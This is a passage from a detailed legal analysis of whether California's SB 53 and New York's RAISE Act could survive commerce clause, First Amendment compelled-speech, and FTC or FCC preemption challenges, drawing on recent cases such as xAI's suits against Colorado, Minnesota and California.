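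Other appeals courts have been more receptive to these claims. Perault and Ramaswamy cited a 2025 ruling in which the Eighth Circuit rejected Minnesota's limit on drug prices because it controlled sales between companies outside the state. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not set the terms of sales, and challenges to them would normally go to the Ninth and Second Circuits.

### A law that would fail

Bullock gave a state law that exempts developers headquartered in that state as an example of one that would probably be unconstitutional. If California amended SB 53 in this way, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would no longer have to publish frameworks or report incidents, while Microsoft and Amazon, both based in Washington State, would still face penalties of up to $1 million if they didn't.

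A court would strike down the exemption without weighing its burdens against its benefits, unless California could show that it had no neutral way to achieve a legitimate goal. California could hardly show this, because a model from San Francisco is as dangerous as one from Seattle. In *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), the Supreme Court applied this rule to strike down New York and Michigan laws that let in-state wineries ship directly to customers on easier terms than out-of-state wineries.

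SB 53 does nearly the opposite of discriminating against out-of-state companies, since its heaviest duties fall mostly on Californian ones. The heaviest duties in New York's RAISE Act fall mostly on companies from other states, but that alone is not discrimination. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld Maryland's ban on oil refiners owning gas stations in the state, even though every affected refiner came from outside it.

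The RAISE Act contains one small in-state preference, an exemption for accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research on AI. A Massachusetts university that trained a frontier model and made it available in New York could object that Columbia would be exempt and it would not. An AI company would struggle to make the same objection, because discrimination claims usually require the favored and disfavored parties to compete with each other. If a court agreed with the Massachusetts university, it could extend or remove the exemption and leave the rest of the act in force.

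### Colorado

xAI, which develops the Grok models, brought the commerce clause argument to court on 9 April 2026, when it sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. It challenged the state's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which was due to take effect on 30 June. Two of the six claims in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) rested on limits to state power over interstate commerce. The others concerned free speech, vagueness and equal protection.

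xAI's claim about out-of-state conduct was stronger than any available against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Colorado's law protected Colorado residents wherever they were. xAI imagined a Colorado resident on a trip who visits a clinic in another state, where staff use Grok to help make a medical decision. xAI could be liable in Colorado even though it built Grok in California and sold it to a company with no Colorado offices.

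In its balancing claim, xAI argued that it would have to change Grok nationwide, and perhaps retrain it, to satisfy one state. It called the law's benefits speculative because the legislature had made no findings that AI systems were discriminating and other laws already banned discrimination. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are less vulnerable on both points because they do not require developers to change what a model says and they overlap much less with older laws.

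The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that the Justice Department asked on 24 April to join the case on xAI's side. Weiser did not oppose the request, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gives the federal government a right to intervene in certain equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the government's complaint argued that Colorado's law violated equal protection in two ways. The department's claims in its first case against a state AI law therefore did not involve interstate commerce or frontier safety.

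That day the parties also asked the court to pause enforcement, and on 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the pause. His order bars Weiser from starting enforcement or an investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block while a case proceeds. The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. xAI does not have to file its request until 28 days after the state finishes the rules implementing the law.

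The judge only approved an agreement between the parties, noting that it would save them the cost of litigating, so nobody had to show that the law was unconstitutional. Some accounts made this sound like a victory on the merits. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation in June, said the task force had won its first legal challenge and that the court had "fully blocked enforcement."

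Governor Polis signed the narrower replacement law on 14 May. As of 16 November, the docket contained no request for an injunction, no amended complaint and no ruling on any of xAI's claims. The only entries since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal.

The Colorado case is poor evidence of how SB 53 would fare, because Colorado's leaders had wanted to change their law for two years. Weiser had called the law "really problematic" in 2025, and xAI quoted him in its complaint. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opposes federal preemption and would be much less likely to agree to a pause.

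### Minnesota

The Justice Department's other known intervention was more limited. In May 2026 Minnesota banned "nudification" tools, which turn a real person's picture into a fake nude image. The state may seek penalties of up to $500,000, and victims may sue for damages. xAI sued three days before the law took effect on 1 August, arguing mainly that the ban violates the First Amendment.

It asked for an emergency order to block enforcement before that date. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the state wanted the court to hear the injunction request on the regular schedule instead. The law took effect as planned.

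On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, in which it gives a court its views without joining the case. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* reported that the department argued that the state law goes further than federal law but took no position on the injunction. Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* added that the department warned of a patchwork of state rules that could hold back the industry. Minnesota defends the ban partly as a measure against child sexual abuse material. The filing is thus an early sign that the executive order's child-safety exception, which limits only what the White House proposes to Congress, does not keep the department out of such cases.

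Judge Donovan Frank refused the injunction on 4 September. He found that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State," CBS News reported. He also doubted that xAI faced serious harm, because it had waited almost three months to sue. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes him as writing that a company with a genuine fear of irreparable harm "would have acted more quickly."

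On 2 October the Eighth Circuit blocked the law during xAI's appeal, according to a Reuters report carried by MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. xAI has now stopped enforcement in two states without winning a reasoned decision in either. Readers can't tell from the Minnesota order how the judges viewed the commerce clause or whether the department's statement influenced them.

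### Who could sue over SB 53 or the RAISE Act

In December 2025 Bullock knew of no company lawsuit against the best-known state AI laws. Accounts of the litigation from spring and summer 2026 do not mention one over SB 53 or the RAISE Act either, although one may have been filed since. In Andreessen Horowitz's *The Dormant Commerce Clause Explained*, three appellate lawyers discussed how the doctrine might apply to SB 53.

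To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must be injured by the law in a way the court can remedy, but it does not have to break the law first. xAI's reasoning in Colorado would work for any large frontier developer, since the act covers the company, compliance would cost it money, and the attorney general can enforce the act and has not promised to hold back. Minnesota argued that xAI lacked standing to assert other people's rights, according to Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026). That objection would matter less here, because the frontier laws regulate the developers themselves.

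Smaller companies would find it harder to sue. A startup that has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations has no duties under either act, so it has no basis to sue unless it has concrete plans to cross that threshold. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has some duties but does not face the acts' civil penalties, so it would have more trouble showing a real threat of enforcement. An investor such as Andreessen Horowitz generally cannot sue over harm to a company it partly owns. The clearest right to sue therefore belongs to frontier developers with higher revenue, which can most easily afford to comply.

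Most of those companies have little reason to sue. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it. A trade association such as CCIA could sue in its own name if at least one member has standing, which would spare that member some publicity.

xAI is the likeliest plaintiff. In December 2025 it sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Jenner & Block reported in spring 2026 that a district court had refused to block that law and that xAI's appeal was pending. SB 53 was about to take effect when xAI filed that suit, and it too applies to large developers in Palo Alto, where xAI has its headquarters.

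A developer could ask a New York court for an injunction before the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. xAI sued Colorado 82 days before its law was due to take effect. But New York finished amending its act months ago, and a company that filed in December 2026 would have waited even longer than xAI did in Minnesota. Judge Frank's reasoning would count against it, although neither his decision nor the Eighth Circuit's order binds a court in New York. The company could reply that it can never recover its compliance costs from the state, which some courts accept as irreparable harm. That argument would be harder to make in California, where companies have been complying with SB 53 for almost a year. A developer there could also wait for the attorney general to sue it under the act, then raise the commerce clause as a defense.

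The Justice Department faces additional obstacles if no company sues. The federal statute that lets private parties sue state officials for violating the Constitution does not cover suits by the United States, so the department would have to rely on a court's general power to stop unlawful conduct and show an injury to the federal government's own interests. It made a similar attempt in May 2025, when it sued New York and Vermont, partly on commerce clause grounds, over laws that charge fossil fuel companies for climate damage.

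For AI, the department might argue that state laws raise the price of the services federal agencies buy. But SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and the effect of a few reports on prices would be hard to detect. The department would also need evidence from developers about their costs, and several have publicly supported SB 53.

Intervening in somebody else's case would be easier, but the department could not use the route it took in Colorado. The right to intervene under the Civil Rights Act applies to claims of discrimination by race, sex and similar characteristics, which a challenge to SB 53 would not involve. The department would have to ask the judge's permission to join, or file a statement of interest as it did in Minnesota. Bullock also inferred from the lack of private suits that the department probably has few good cases to bring,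 since a company facing a costly and plausibly unlawful state law could challenge it without federal help.

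## Whether mandatory safety disclosures are compelled speech

A developer that sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act would have a stronger case under the First Amendment than under the commerce clause. Both acts work mainly by making companies publish and report information, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. The December order also directs the commerce secretary to list state laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. Most of the two acts would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, but the requirement that large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments is the most likely to fail.

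### How courts judge a duty to speak

Companies have free speech rights, but courts give less protection to commercial speech, which is roughly advertising and other speech connected to a sale. When a law makes a business say something, a court applies one of three tests.

| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | The law dictates what a speaker says, and the speech is not commercial | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it, with no less restrictive alternative |
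| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*, 1980) | Commercial speech in general | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |

The choice of test often decides the case. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, discuss SB 53 and the RAISE Act among other laws. They write that laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, while most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer*. A challenger therefore tries to show that the required speech is not commercial, or at least that it is controversial.

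*Zauderer* involved an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court let the state require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Some judges would apply the test only to disclosures that correct misleading advertising, as this one did. Sokhansanj and Arnold call this a minority view. If it prevailed, California and New York could not rely on *Zauderer* for most of their disclosure rules, which do not correct advertising.

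*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited when the lighter *Zauderer* test applies. California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services, not the centers' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic." The Court said it was not questioning the legality of long-accepted health and safety warnings, or of purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. California would rely on that passage to defend SB 53.

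Lower courts have since struggled to decide how controversial a required disclosure can be. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a Berkeley ordinance that made shops warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets, although it acknowledged disagreement over how dangerous the phones' radiation was. Later rulings rejected cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

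### *X Corp. v. Bonta*

In 2022 California passed AB 587, which required social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue to post their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year. Each report had to state whether the company's terms defined certain categories of content, including hate speech, extremism, disinformation and foreign political interference, and include any definitions. It also had to describe the company's policies on each category and give the number of posts the company had flagged. Penalties could reach $15,000 per violation per day.

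X Corp., which owns X (formerly Twitter), sued in 2023. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law, reasoning that companies only had to describe policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit reversed in September 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith wrote that the reports did not propose a sale, were not advertisements, and were not something companies had an economic reason to write. He accepted that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but not its "opinions about and reasons for those policies."

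California argued that the law only required companies to be transparent about a product. Smith answered with a hypothetical law requiring a platform to disclose its managers' political affiliations. Some customers would want to know, but their interest would not make the disclosure commercial speech. A company without a policy could report that it had none, but that option did not save the law.

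The panel therefore applied strict scrutiny, which California did not claim the law could pass. Smith thought the state could have asked whether a company moderated a category of content without making it publish a definition, though he did not say that such a law would be valid. The panel left open whether California could require the rest of the report, such as how the company responds to users' complaints.

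A month earlier, the same three judges had blocked a California requirement that online services report the risk that their products would expose children to harmful content, and their plans to reduce it. Commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank, quotes the panel's objection that the rule "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State." That objection does not apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither requires developers to judge what other people say. But the panel also objected that the reports required businesses to "opine on" a risk, which a catastrophic risk assessment also requires.

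### The climate disclosure ruling

The Ninth Circuit gave challengers a closer precedent on 9 November 2026 in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which concerns two California laws from 2023. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Scott Wiener, SB 53's sponsor, also wrote SB 253, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change.

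A divided panel let California collect figures on companies' own emissions and emissions from the energy they buy. The majority treated these figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors (National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026)). The panel found that the duty to report emissions by suppliers and customers, and all of SB 261, were probably unconstitutional.

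Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains what was wrong with the risk reports. Companies would have to predict uncertain events, such as future legislation and lawsuits, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy, all on a politically contested subject and within a framework the state prescribed. The panel applied strict scrutiny and found that California had two less restrictive options, encouraging voluntary reports or regulating emissions directly. The ruling settles only what the state may enforce while the case continues, and the trial court has yet to decide the merits.

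### xAI's suit over training data

The closest current case on AI is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's training-data law, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering twelve topics, including the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information. xAI claimed that the law compels speech, exposes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and is too vague. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, called the disclosure rules modest but thought the suit worth following as a preview of future constitutional arguments.

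On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, reprints long extracts from the ruling. xAI had argued that the state wanted to expose biased data and so influence what xAI's models say. Bernal found that the language xAI quoted came from a labor group that supported the bill, and that no provision of the statute was aimed at steering a model's outputs. He held that the required summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models.

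Bernal said he might be inclined to think the summaries would pass *Zauderer*. But the Supreme Court had rarely used that test outside cases about misleading advertising, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, he wrote, xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" but had not shown that it was likely to win. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* describes the decision as upholding the law, but Bernal only declined to block it before trial.

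xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, took California's side. Its brief, summarized in the Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, argued that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. The judges appeared skeptical of xAI and cited recent rulings upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

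If California wins, the decision will help it defend the factual parts of SB 53. It may have little bearing on risk assessments, because a summary of training data is more like a company's own emissions figures than a climate-risk report. xAI's other two claims would be weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both acts let companies redact trade secrets, and both list the topics a framework must cover, much like the list that persuaded Bernal that AB 2013 was probably clear enough.

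### The duties one by one

Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report that gives a model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar details. A court would probably uphold this requirement under either of the two lighter tests, because these are plain facts about a product.

Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Suppose a company gives a new model 200 questions about growing dangerous viruses, and the model answers 120 correctly. The 60 percent score is a fact, but the company must also report what it concluded about catastrophic risk, for example that the model does not materially raise the chance of a mass-casualty attack. That conclusion is a prediction about what strangers might do with the model, and it relies on the legislature's definition of catastrophic risk. The subject is also politically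 contested, since the leaked draft of the December order dismissed such risks as speculation. The Ninth Circuit blocked the climate-risk reports because of these features, so this duty is the most exposed to a compelled-speech challenge.

California's best reply is that the assessment concerns the company's own product, while a climate-risk report covers how weather, legislation and court rulings might affect the company. Product warnings are a familiar kind of commercial speech. The reply is reasonable, but it may not be enough under *X Corp.*, where the state also said it was only asking about a product.

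The safety framework requirement is somewhat safer from a compelled-speech challenge. A challenger would argue that setting thresholds for catastrophic capabilities requires a company to accept that such capabilities are a serious prospect, and so to adopt the state's view of a disputed question. The state would answer that each company describes its own practices and then has to follow them. A company that thinks the danger is remote could set its thresholds accordingly.

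This answer is stronger than the similar one that failed in *X Corp.*, because a framework is an operating plan that binds the company. Federal law has long required many chemical plants to file risk management plans that include worst-case accident scenarios, and a court that blocked the frameworks would have to explain why AI developers should be treated differently.

Two parts of the framework duty would still be hard to defend. The company must publish a justification whenever it makes a material change, and Smith treated a company's reasons for its policies as noncommercial speech. The framework must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally, and it is difficult to connect that disclosure to a sale when outsiders can't buy the models.

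Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts rather than judgments, tie disclosures to products, and avoid making businesses adopt the government's framing of contested issues. SB 53 and the RAISE Act only partly follow this advice. Sokhansanj and Arnold nevertheless conclude that AI transparency laws remain viable.

Incident reports are much less exposed to a compelled-speech challenge because they go to the state in confidence and consist mostly of facts. Governments routinely require businesses to report accidents, and a confidential report does not make a company take a public position. The weak point is that the developer must explain why an event qualifies, which can mean saying that it showed "materially increased catastrophic risk." The summaries about internal models require more judgment, but they are also confidential.

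The ban on misleading statements restricts speech instead of compelling it. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so either state could penalize a company for claiming in a system card that it had run a test it never ran. An executive's newspaper article about the future of AI is not commercial speech, and even deliberate lies can have some protection outside that category. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith makes a First Amendment conflict over such an article unlikely.

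### If a court applied strict scrutiny

Preventing mass deaths is a more compelling interest than informing investors, so California would probably pass the first half of the test. It would have more trouble showing that publication is necessary. A California Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as focusing on transparency to ensure safety. The state lost the climate case partly because it had no evidence that the reports would reduce emissions. Here it would need evidence that publishing risk assessments makes developers more careful.

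A challenger would also point out that the largest developers already published frameworks voluntarily. The state could reply that a company may drop a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. The state would have more difficulty answering the suggestion that companies could send it their risk assessments confidentially, because both acts already accept confidential submission for internal models.

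New York may have an easier time in court. Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind the Second Circuit, which has applied *Zauderer* more generously. It upheld Vermont's labeling requirement for products containing mercury in 2001 and New York City's requirement that restaurants post calorie counts on menus in 2009. But both laws required companies to disclose simple facts, and New York could later use its power to add reporting duties by rule to demand more opinions from companies.

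The Justice Department could support a developer's suit but would struggle to bring its own, since the speech rights belong to the companies. If a developer won, the severability clauses in both acts would probably preserve the other duties. The legislatures could then require confidential assessments or regulate the models themselves, much as the climate panel suggested regulating emissions. New York's original bill would have regulated models directly by banning the release of dangerous ones. Such a ban would compel less speech than the present act, though developers might argue that releasing a model is itself speech.

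## Preemption by federal agencies

The Justice Department cannot yet argue that federal regulations preempt SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because no agency has issued regulations on the subject. The December order therefore told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws, and the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI developers. The FTC's theory does not fit SB 53 or the RAISE Act. An FCC standard would fit them closely, but the FCC almost certainly lacks the power to issue one.

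### When an agency can override state law

A valid federal regulation displaces state law just as a statute does. In *Fidelity Federal v. de la Cuesta* (1982), a federal board's regulation allowed savings and loan associations to demand full repayment of a mortgage when the owner sold the house. California's courts had restricted that practice, and the Supreme Court held that the regulation overrode the restriction.

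A federal agency can preempt state law only if Congress has given it power over the subject, expressly or by implication. The Supreme Court wrote in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency cannot do so "unless and until Congress confers power upon it." The FCC had tried to dictate how states accounted for the depreciation of telephone equipment when they set local rates, and the Court ruled against it because Congress had left local service to the states.

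The agency must also act with the force of law, usually by adopting a rule after public notice and comment, rather than just stating an opinion. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's statement, in the introduction to a labeling rule, that federal law preempted certain lawsuits over drug warnings. The Court let an injured patient keep her damages.

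Courts now decide for themselves whether an agency has the power it claims. Under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), they accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute, until *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but a judge must find that grant in the statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides an issue of great economic or political importance.

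### The FTC's theory of compelled deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek public comment on a proposed statement about how Section 5 applies to AI.

The FTC believes that AI companies have represented, "explicitly and implicitly," that their systems faithfully pursue the goals users give them, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Customers rely on this, and the FTC cites data showing that they accept AI answers without checking them more than 90 percent of the time, according to Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026). The FTC therefore argues that a company deceives its customers if it secretly trains its model to distort factual answers for ideological reasons.

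The FTC then extends this reasoning to state law. A company that distorts its model's answers to satisfy a state still deceives people, and the FTC Act has no exception for compliance with state law, as National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* (2026) explains. If a state requires what Section 5 forbids, a company cannot obey both, and federal law prevails. The FTC concedes that its statute has no express preemption clause, so the whole theory depends on implied conflict preemption.

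The FTC also limited the theory. Hallucinations, the false answers that models give because of technical limitations, do not violate Section 5 by themselves. Companies may block material that the First Amendment clearly does not protect, and may limit their models to prevent cyberattacks. They may also steer a model toward goals that users would not expect, as long as they disclose it. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that the disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and repeated, so a sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough.

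### Colorado's original law as a test

The FTC's main example is Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state had replaced seven weeks before the vote. The FTC argued that the original law pressured companies to avoid any output that might lead to a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for a protected group even without intent to discriminate.

Bullock had examined this theory when Trump signed the order and thought states would probably win. Colorado required developers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which the law defined as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact. The law did not require any false output. If another valid law already prohibited a result, Colorado's law added a duty to take care to avoid it.

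The FTC's own position on disclosure is an even bigger problem for the theory. Suppose a company stops its applicant-ranking software from using home addresses because they correlate with race. If the company tells employers about the change, it has deceived nobody and has also taken care under Colorado law. It can obey both federal and Colorado law, so the two do not conflict. Unlike the generic drug makers in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, an AI company needs nobody's permission to add a disclosure, and Colorado's law required extensive disclosures.

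As a fallback, Arnold & Porter suggested, the FTC could argue that the Colorado law is an obstacle to the purpose of Section 5 because it pushes developers toward changes that are hard to disclose fully. This is more plausible than claiming that companies cannot obey both laws, but the same argument would apply to many laws besides AI laws. Mondaq points out that the Illinois Human Rights Act imposes liability for discriminatory AI outputs in employment, and that California recently applied its own employment discrimination law to AI. The main federal employment discrimination statute also prohibits many practices with a disparate impact, so Congress evidently did not think that a duty to avoid such results forces businesses to deceive anyone.

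The theory is also new. Bullock knew of no case in which the FTC had used its power to police deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. Under Lina Khan, Biden's FTC chair, the agency had said nearly the opposite, that selling racially biased algorithms could itself violate Section 5.

In 1989 the FTC tried to override state laws by a different route, issuing a rule against state restrictions on optometrists, such as limits on how many offices one could own. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck the rule down in *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), holding that the FTC Act covers "persons" and that a state acting as a sovereign is not one. Under the new theory, the FTC avoids that ruling by accusing companies of deception rather than states of unfairness. But the theory requires a real conflict between a company's duties under state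 law and under the FTC Act, and Colorado's law did not create one.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act under the same theory

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act regulates what a model says, so the theory does not directly apply to them. Both laws require companies to publish documents that give the public more information about how the companies design and limit their models.

The FTC could argue that the state laws indirectly require changes to a model's output. If a developer writes in its framework that it will train its models to refuse questions about making nerve agents, state law requires it to keep that promise, and a refusal changes the output. But the company chose the restriction itself and published it, so the framework helps to prevent deception, and few users would expect a chatbot to explain nerve agents. The FTC might not consider the published framework prominent enough, but a company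 could add a notice in the chatbot without breaking either state law.

Both acts also prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Section 5 already prohibits much of this conduct, at least when a company is addressing its customers, so state and federal law are aligned on this point.

### What the statement binds, and how people responded

A policy statement tells the public how an agency plans to use its existing powers. It does not bind courts or states or impose new duties on companies. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance and calls the FTC's request for comments on one curious. The comment period does meet one of the Supreme Court's objections in *Wyeth*, where the agency had announced its view on preemption without giving the public a chance to respond. But to give its position the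 force of law, the FTC would have to adopt a formal trade rule, which requires evidence that the deceptive practice is widespread and usually takes years.

TechFreedom (2026), a technology think tank, warned the FTC in March that it had little law to summarize. The FTC's earlier statements on unfairness and deception summarized decided cases, but its consumer protection cases on AI do not appear to have produced any ruling on the merits. TechFreedom also argued that the new statement's section on preemption would be an interpretive rule, meaning an agency's reading of a statute. After *Loper Bright*, courts would owe that reading no deference.

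The statement could still affect companies because the FTC can sue them under Section 5, and even an investigation is expensive. Arnold & Porter thought the risk would extend to businesses that fine-tune another company's model. The Justice Department or a company could also cite the statement in a lawsuit against a state. A judge who found the reasoning persuasive could adopt it, but would not have to.

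Critics focused on the FTC's authority. EPIC (2026) asked the agency on 31 July to rescind the statement, arguing that it had not shown how a company deceives anyone by complying with state law. It also said that "the FTC does not have the authority to preempt state law." That is true of a policy statement but too broad as a general claim, since a valid FTC rule can override a state law that directly conflicts with it. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) called for complete withdrawal and accused the FTC of serving a political agenda. A joint comment signed by EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected on First Amendment grounds that the FTC would be deciding, according to viewpoint, which AI answers are accurate enough.

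The FTC responds to free speech objections by saying it would police only misleading commercial claims. It has also invoked the First Amendment against the states, claiming that a state may not restrict "truthful speech because it might lead another person to commit" discrimination, as quoted in SAN's *FTC takes aim at AI bias*. That argument does not apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which restrict only misleading statements.

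Supporters mostly endorsed the consumer protection part of the FTC's proposed policy statement. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by TechFreedom, agreed that Section 5 has no exemption for AI and cited recent FTC cases over exaggerated claims about AI products. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, wrote in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems had become a consumer protection issue. One can accept both points and still reject the FTC's view of state law. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, thought the FTC had hardly argued for implied preemption.

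The FTC has not finalized the statement. On 29 November, four months after comments closed, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described it as proposed.

### The FCC's disclosure standard

The December order asks the FCC to consider a standard that would override conflicting state laws, which Bullock thought probably include SB 53 and the RAISE Act. As far as public reports show, the FCC has not opened a proceeding. Its deadline depends on the Commerce Department's missing list, and Andy Jung wrote for the WLF in June that the delay had left it "in limbo." The order does not stop the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, from starting early, but Broadband Breakfast's November review of federal action against state AI laws mentions nothing from the FCC.

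Even if the FCC started promptly, it would not produce a rule quickly. When it repealed its net neutrality rules, it took about seven months to go from a formal proposal to a final order, and the repeal took effect about six months later. At that pace, if it proposed an AI standard in January 2027, it would adopt the standard in August 2027. The standard would take effect around February 2028, when the RAISE Act would have been in force for more than a year.

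### Whether the Communications Act covers AI models

The FCC gets its powers mainly from the Communications Act of 1934. Its strongest regulatory powers apply to telecommunications services, which carry information chosen by the user "without change in the form or content." A phone call fits that definition, but a chatbot does not, because it responds to the user's question with an answer the model wrote.

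A chatbot looks more like what the act calls an information service, which offers a capability for generating, storing, transforming or retrieving information over telecommunications. The FCC has very little power over information services. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the agency could regulate them only in support of a specific duty Congress had given it. Training a model is even further from what the act covers, because the developer may not be communicating with anyone.

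The FCC has power over some uses of AI. In 2024 it ruled that a federal restriction on robocalls with an "artificial" voice covers voices generated by AI. Congress had given the FCC authority over those calls, whatever technology produced them. No similar statute covers developers' safety plans.

*Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) is the closest precedent on preemption. The FCC had repealed its net neutrality rules in an order that reclassified broadband as an information service and barred states from adopting similar rules. The D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal but struck down the bar on state rules by 2–1. The majority reasoned that the FCC, by reclassifying broadband, had given up its authority to impose such rules and so could not stop states from imposing them. The court left open whether the repeal might still preempt a particular state rule that conflicted with it.

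The appeals courts that cover California and New York have since followed similar reasoning. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit refused to block California's net neutrality law, and in 2024 the Second Circuit upheld New York's cap on broadband prices for low-income households. A developer that cited an FCC order against SB 53 or the RAISE Act would probably be arguing in one of those circuits.

*Mozilla* is a particular problem for an administration that wants light regulation. The FCC could not declare that AI developers should be free of disclosure rules, because that would repeat the order the court struck down. It would first have to establish that it has authority to regulate AI developers. A later FCC could use that authority to impose stricter rules than California's.

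*Loper Bright* makes preemption by the FCC harder. The court in *Mozilla* accepted the FCC's classification of broadband partly out of deference to the agency. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, which no longer owed that deference, rejected the FCC's attempt to restore net neutrality by reclassifying broadband as a telecommunications service. If the FCC cannot persuade a court that internet access is a telecommunications service, it has little chance of persuading one that a language model is.

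Commentators on both sides of the preemption debate doubt that the FCC could use the Communications Act to preempt state AI laws. Bullock cites Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who concluded that trying to do so would be "a Quixotic exercise in futility." Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, largely agreed. After the AI Action Plan raised the idea in 2025, Carr said only that the FCC was "taking a look" at its authority.

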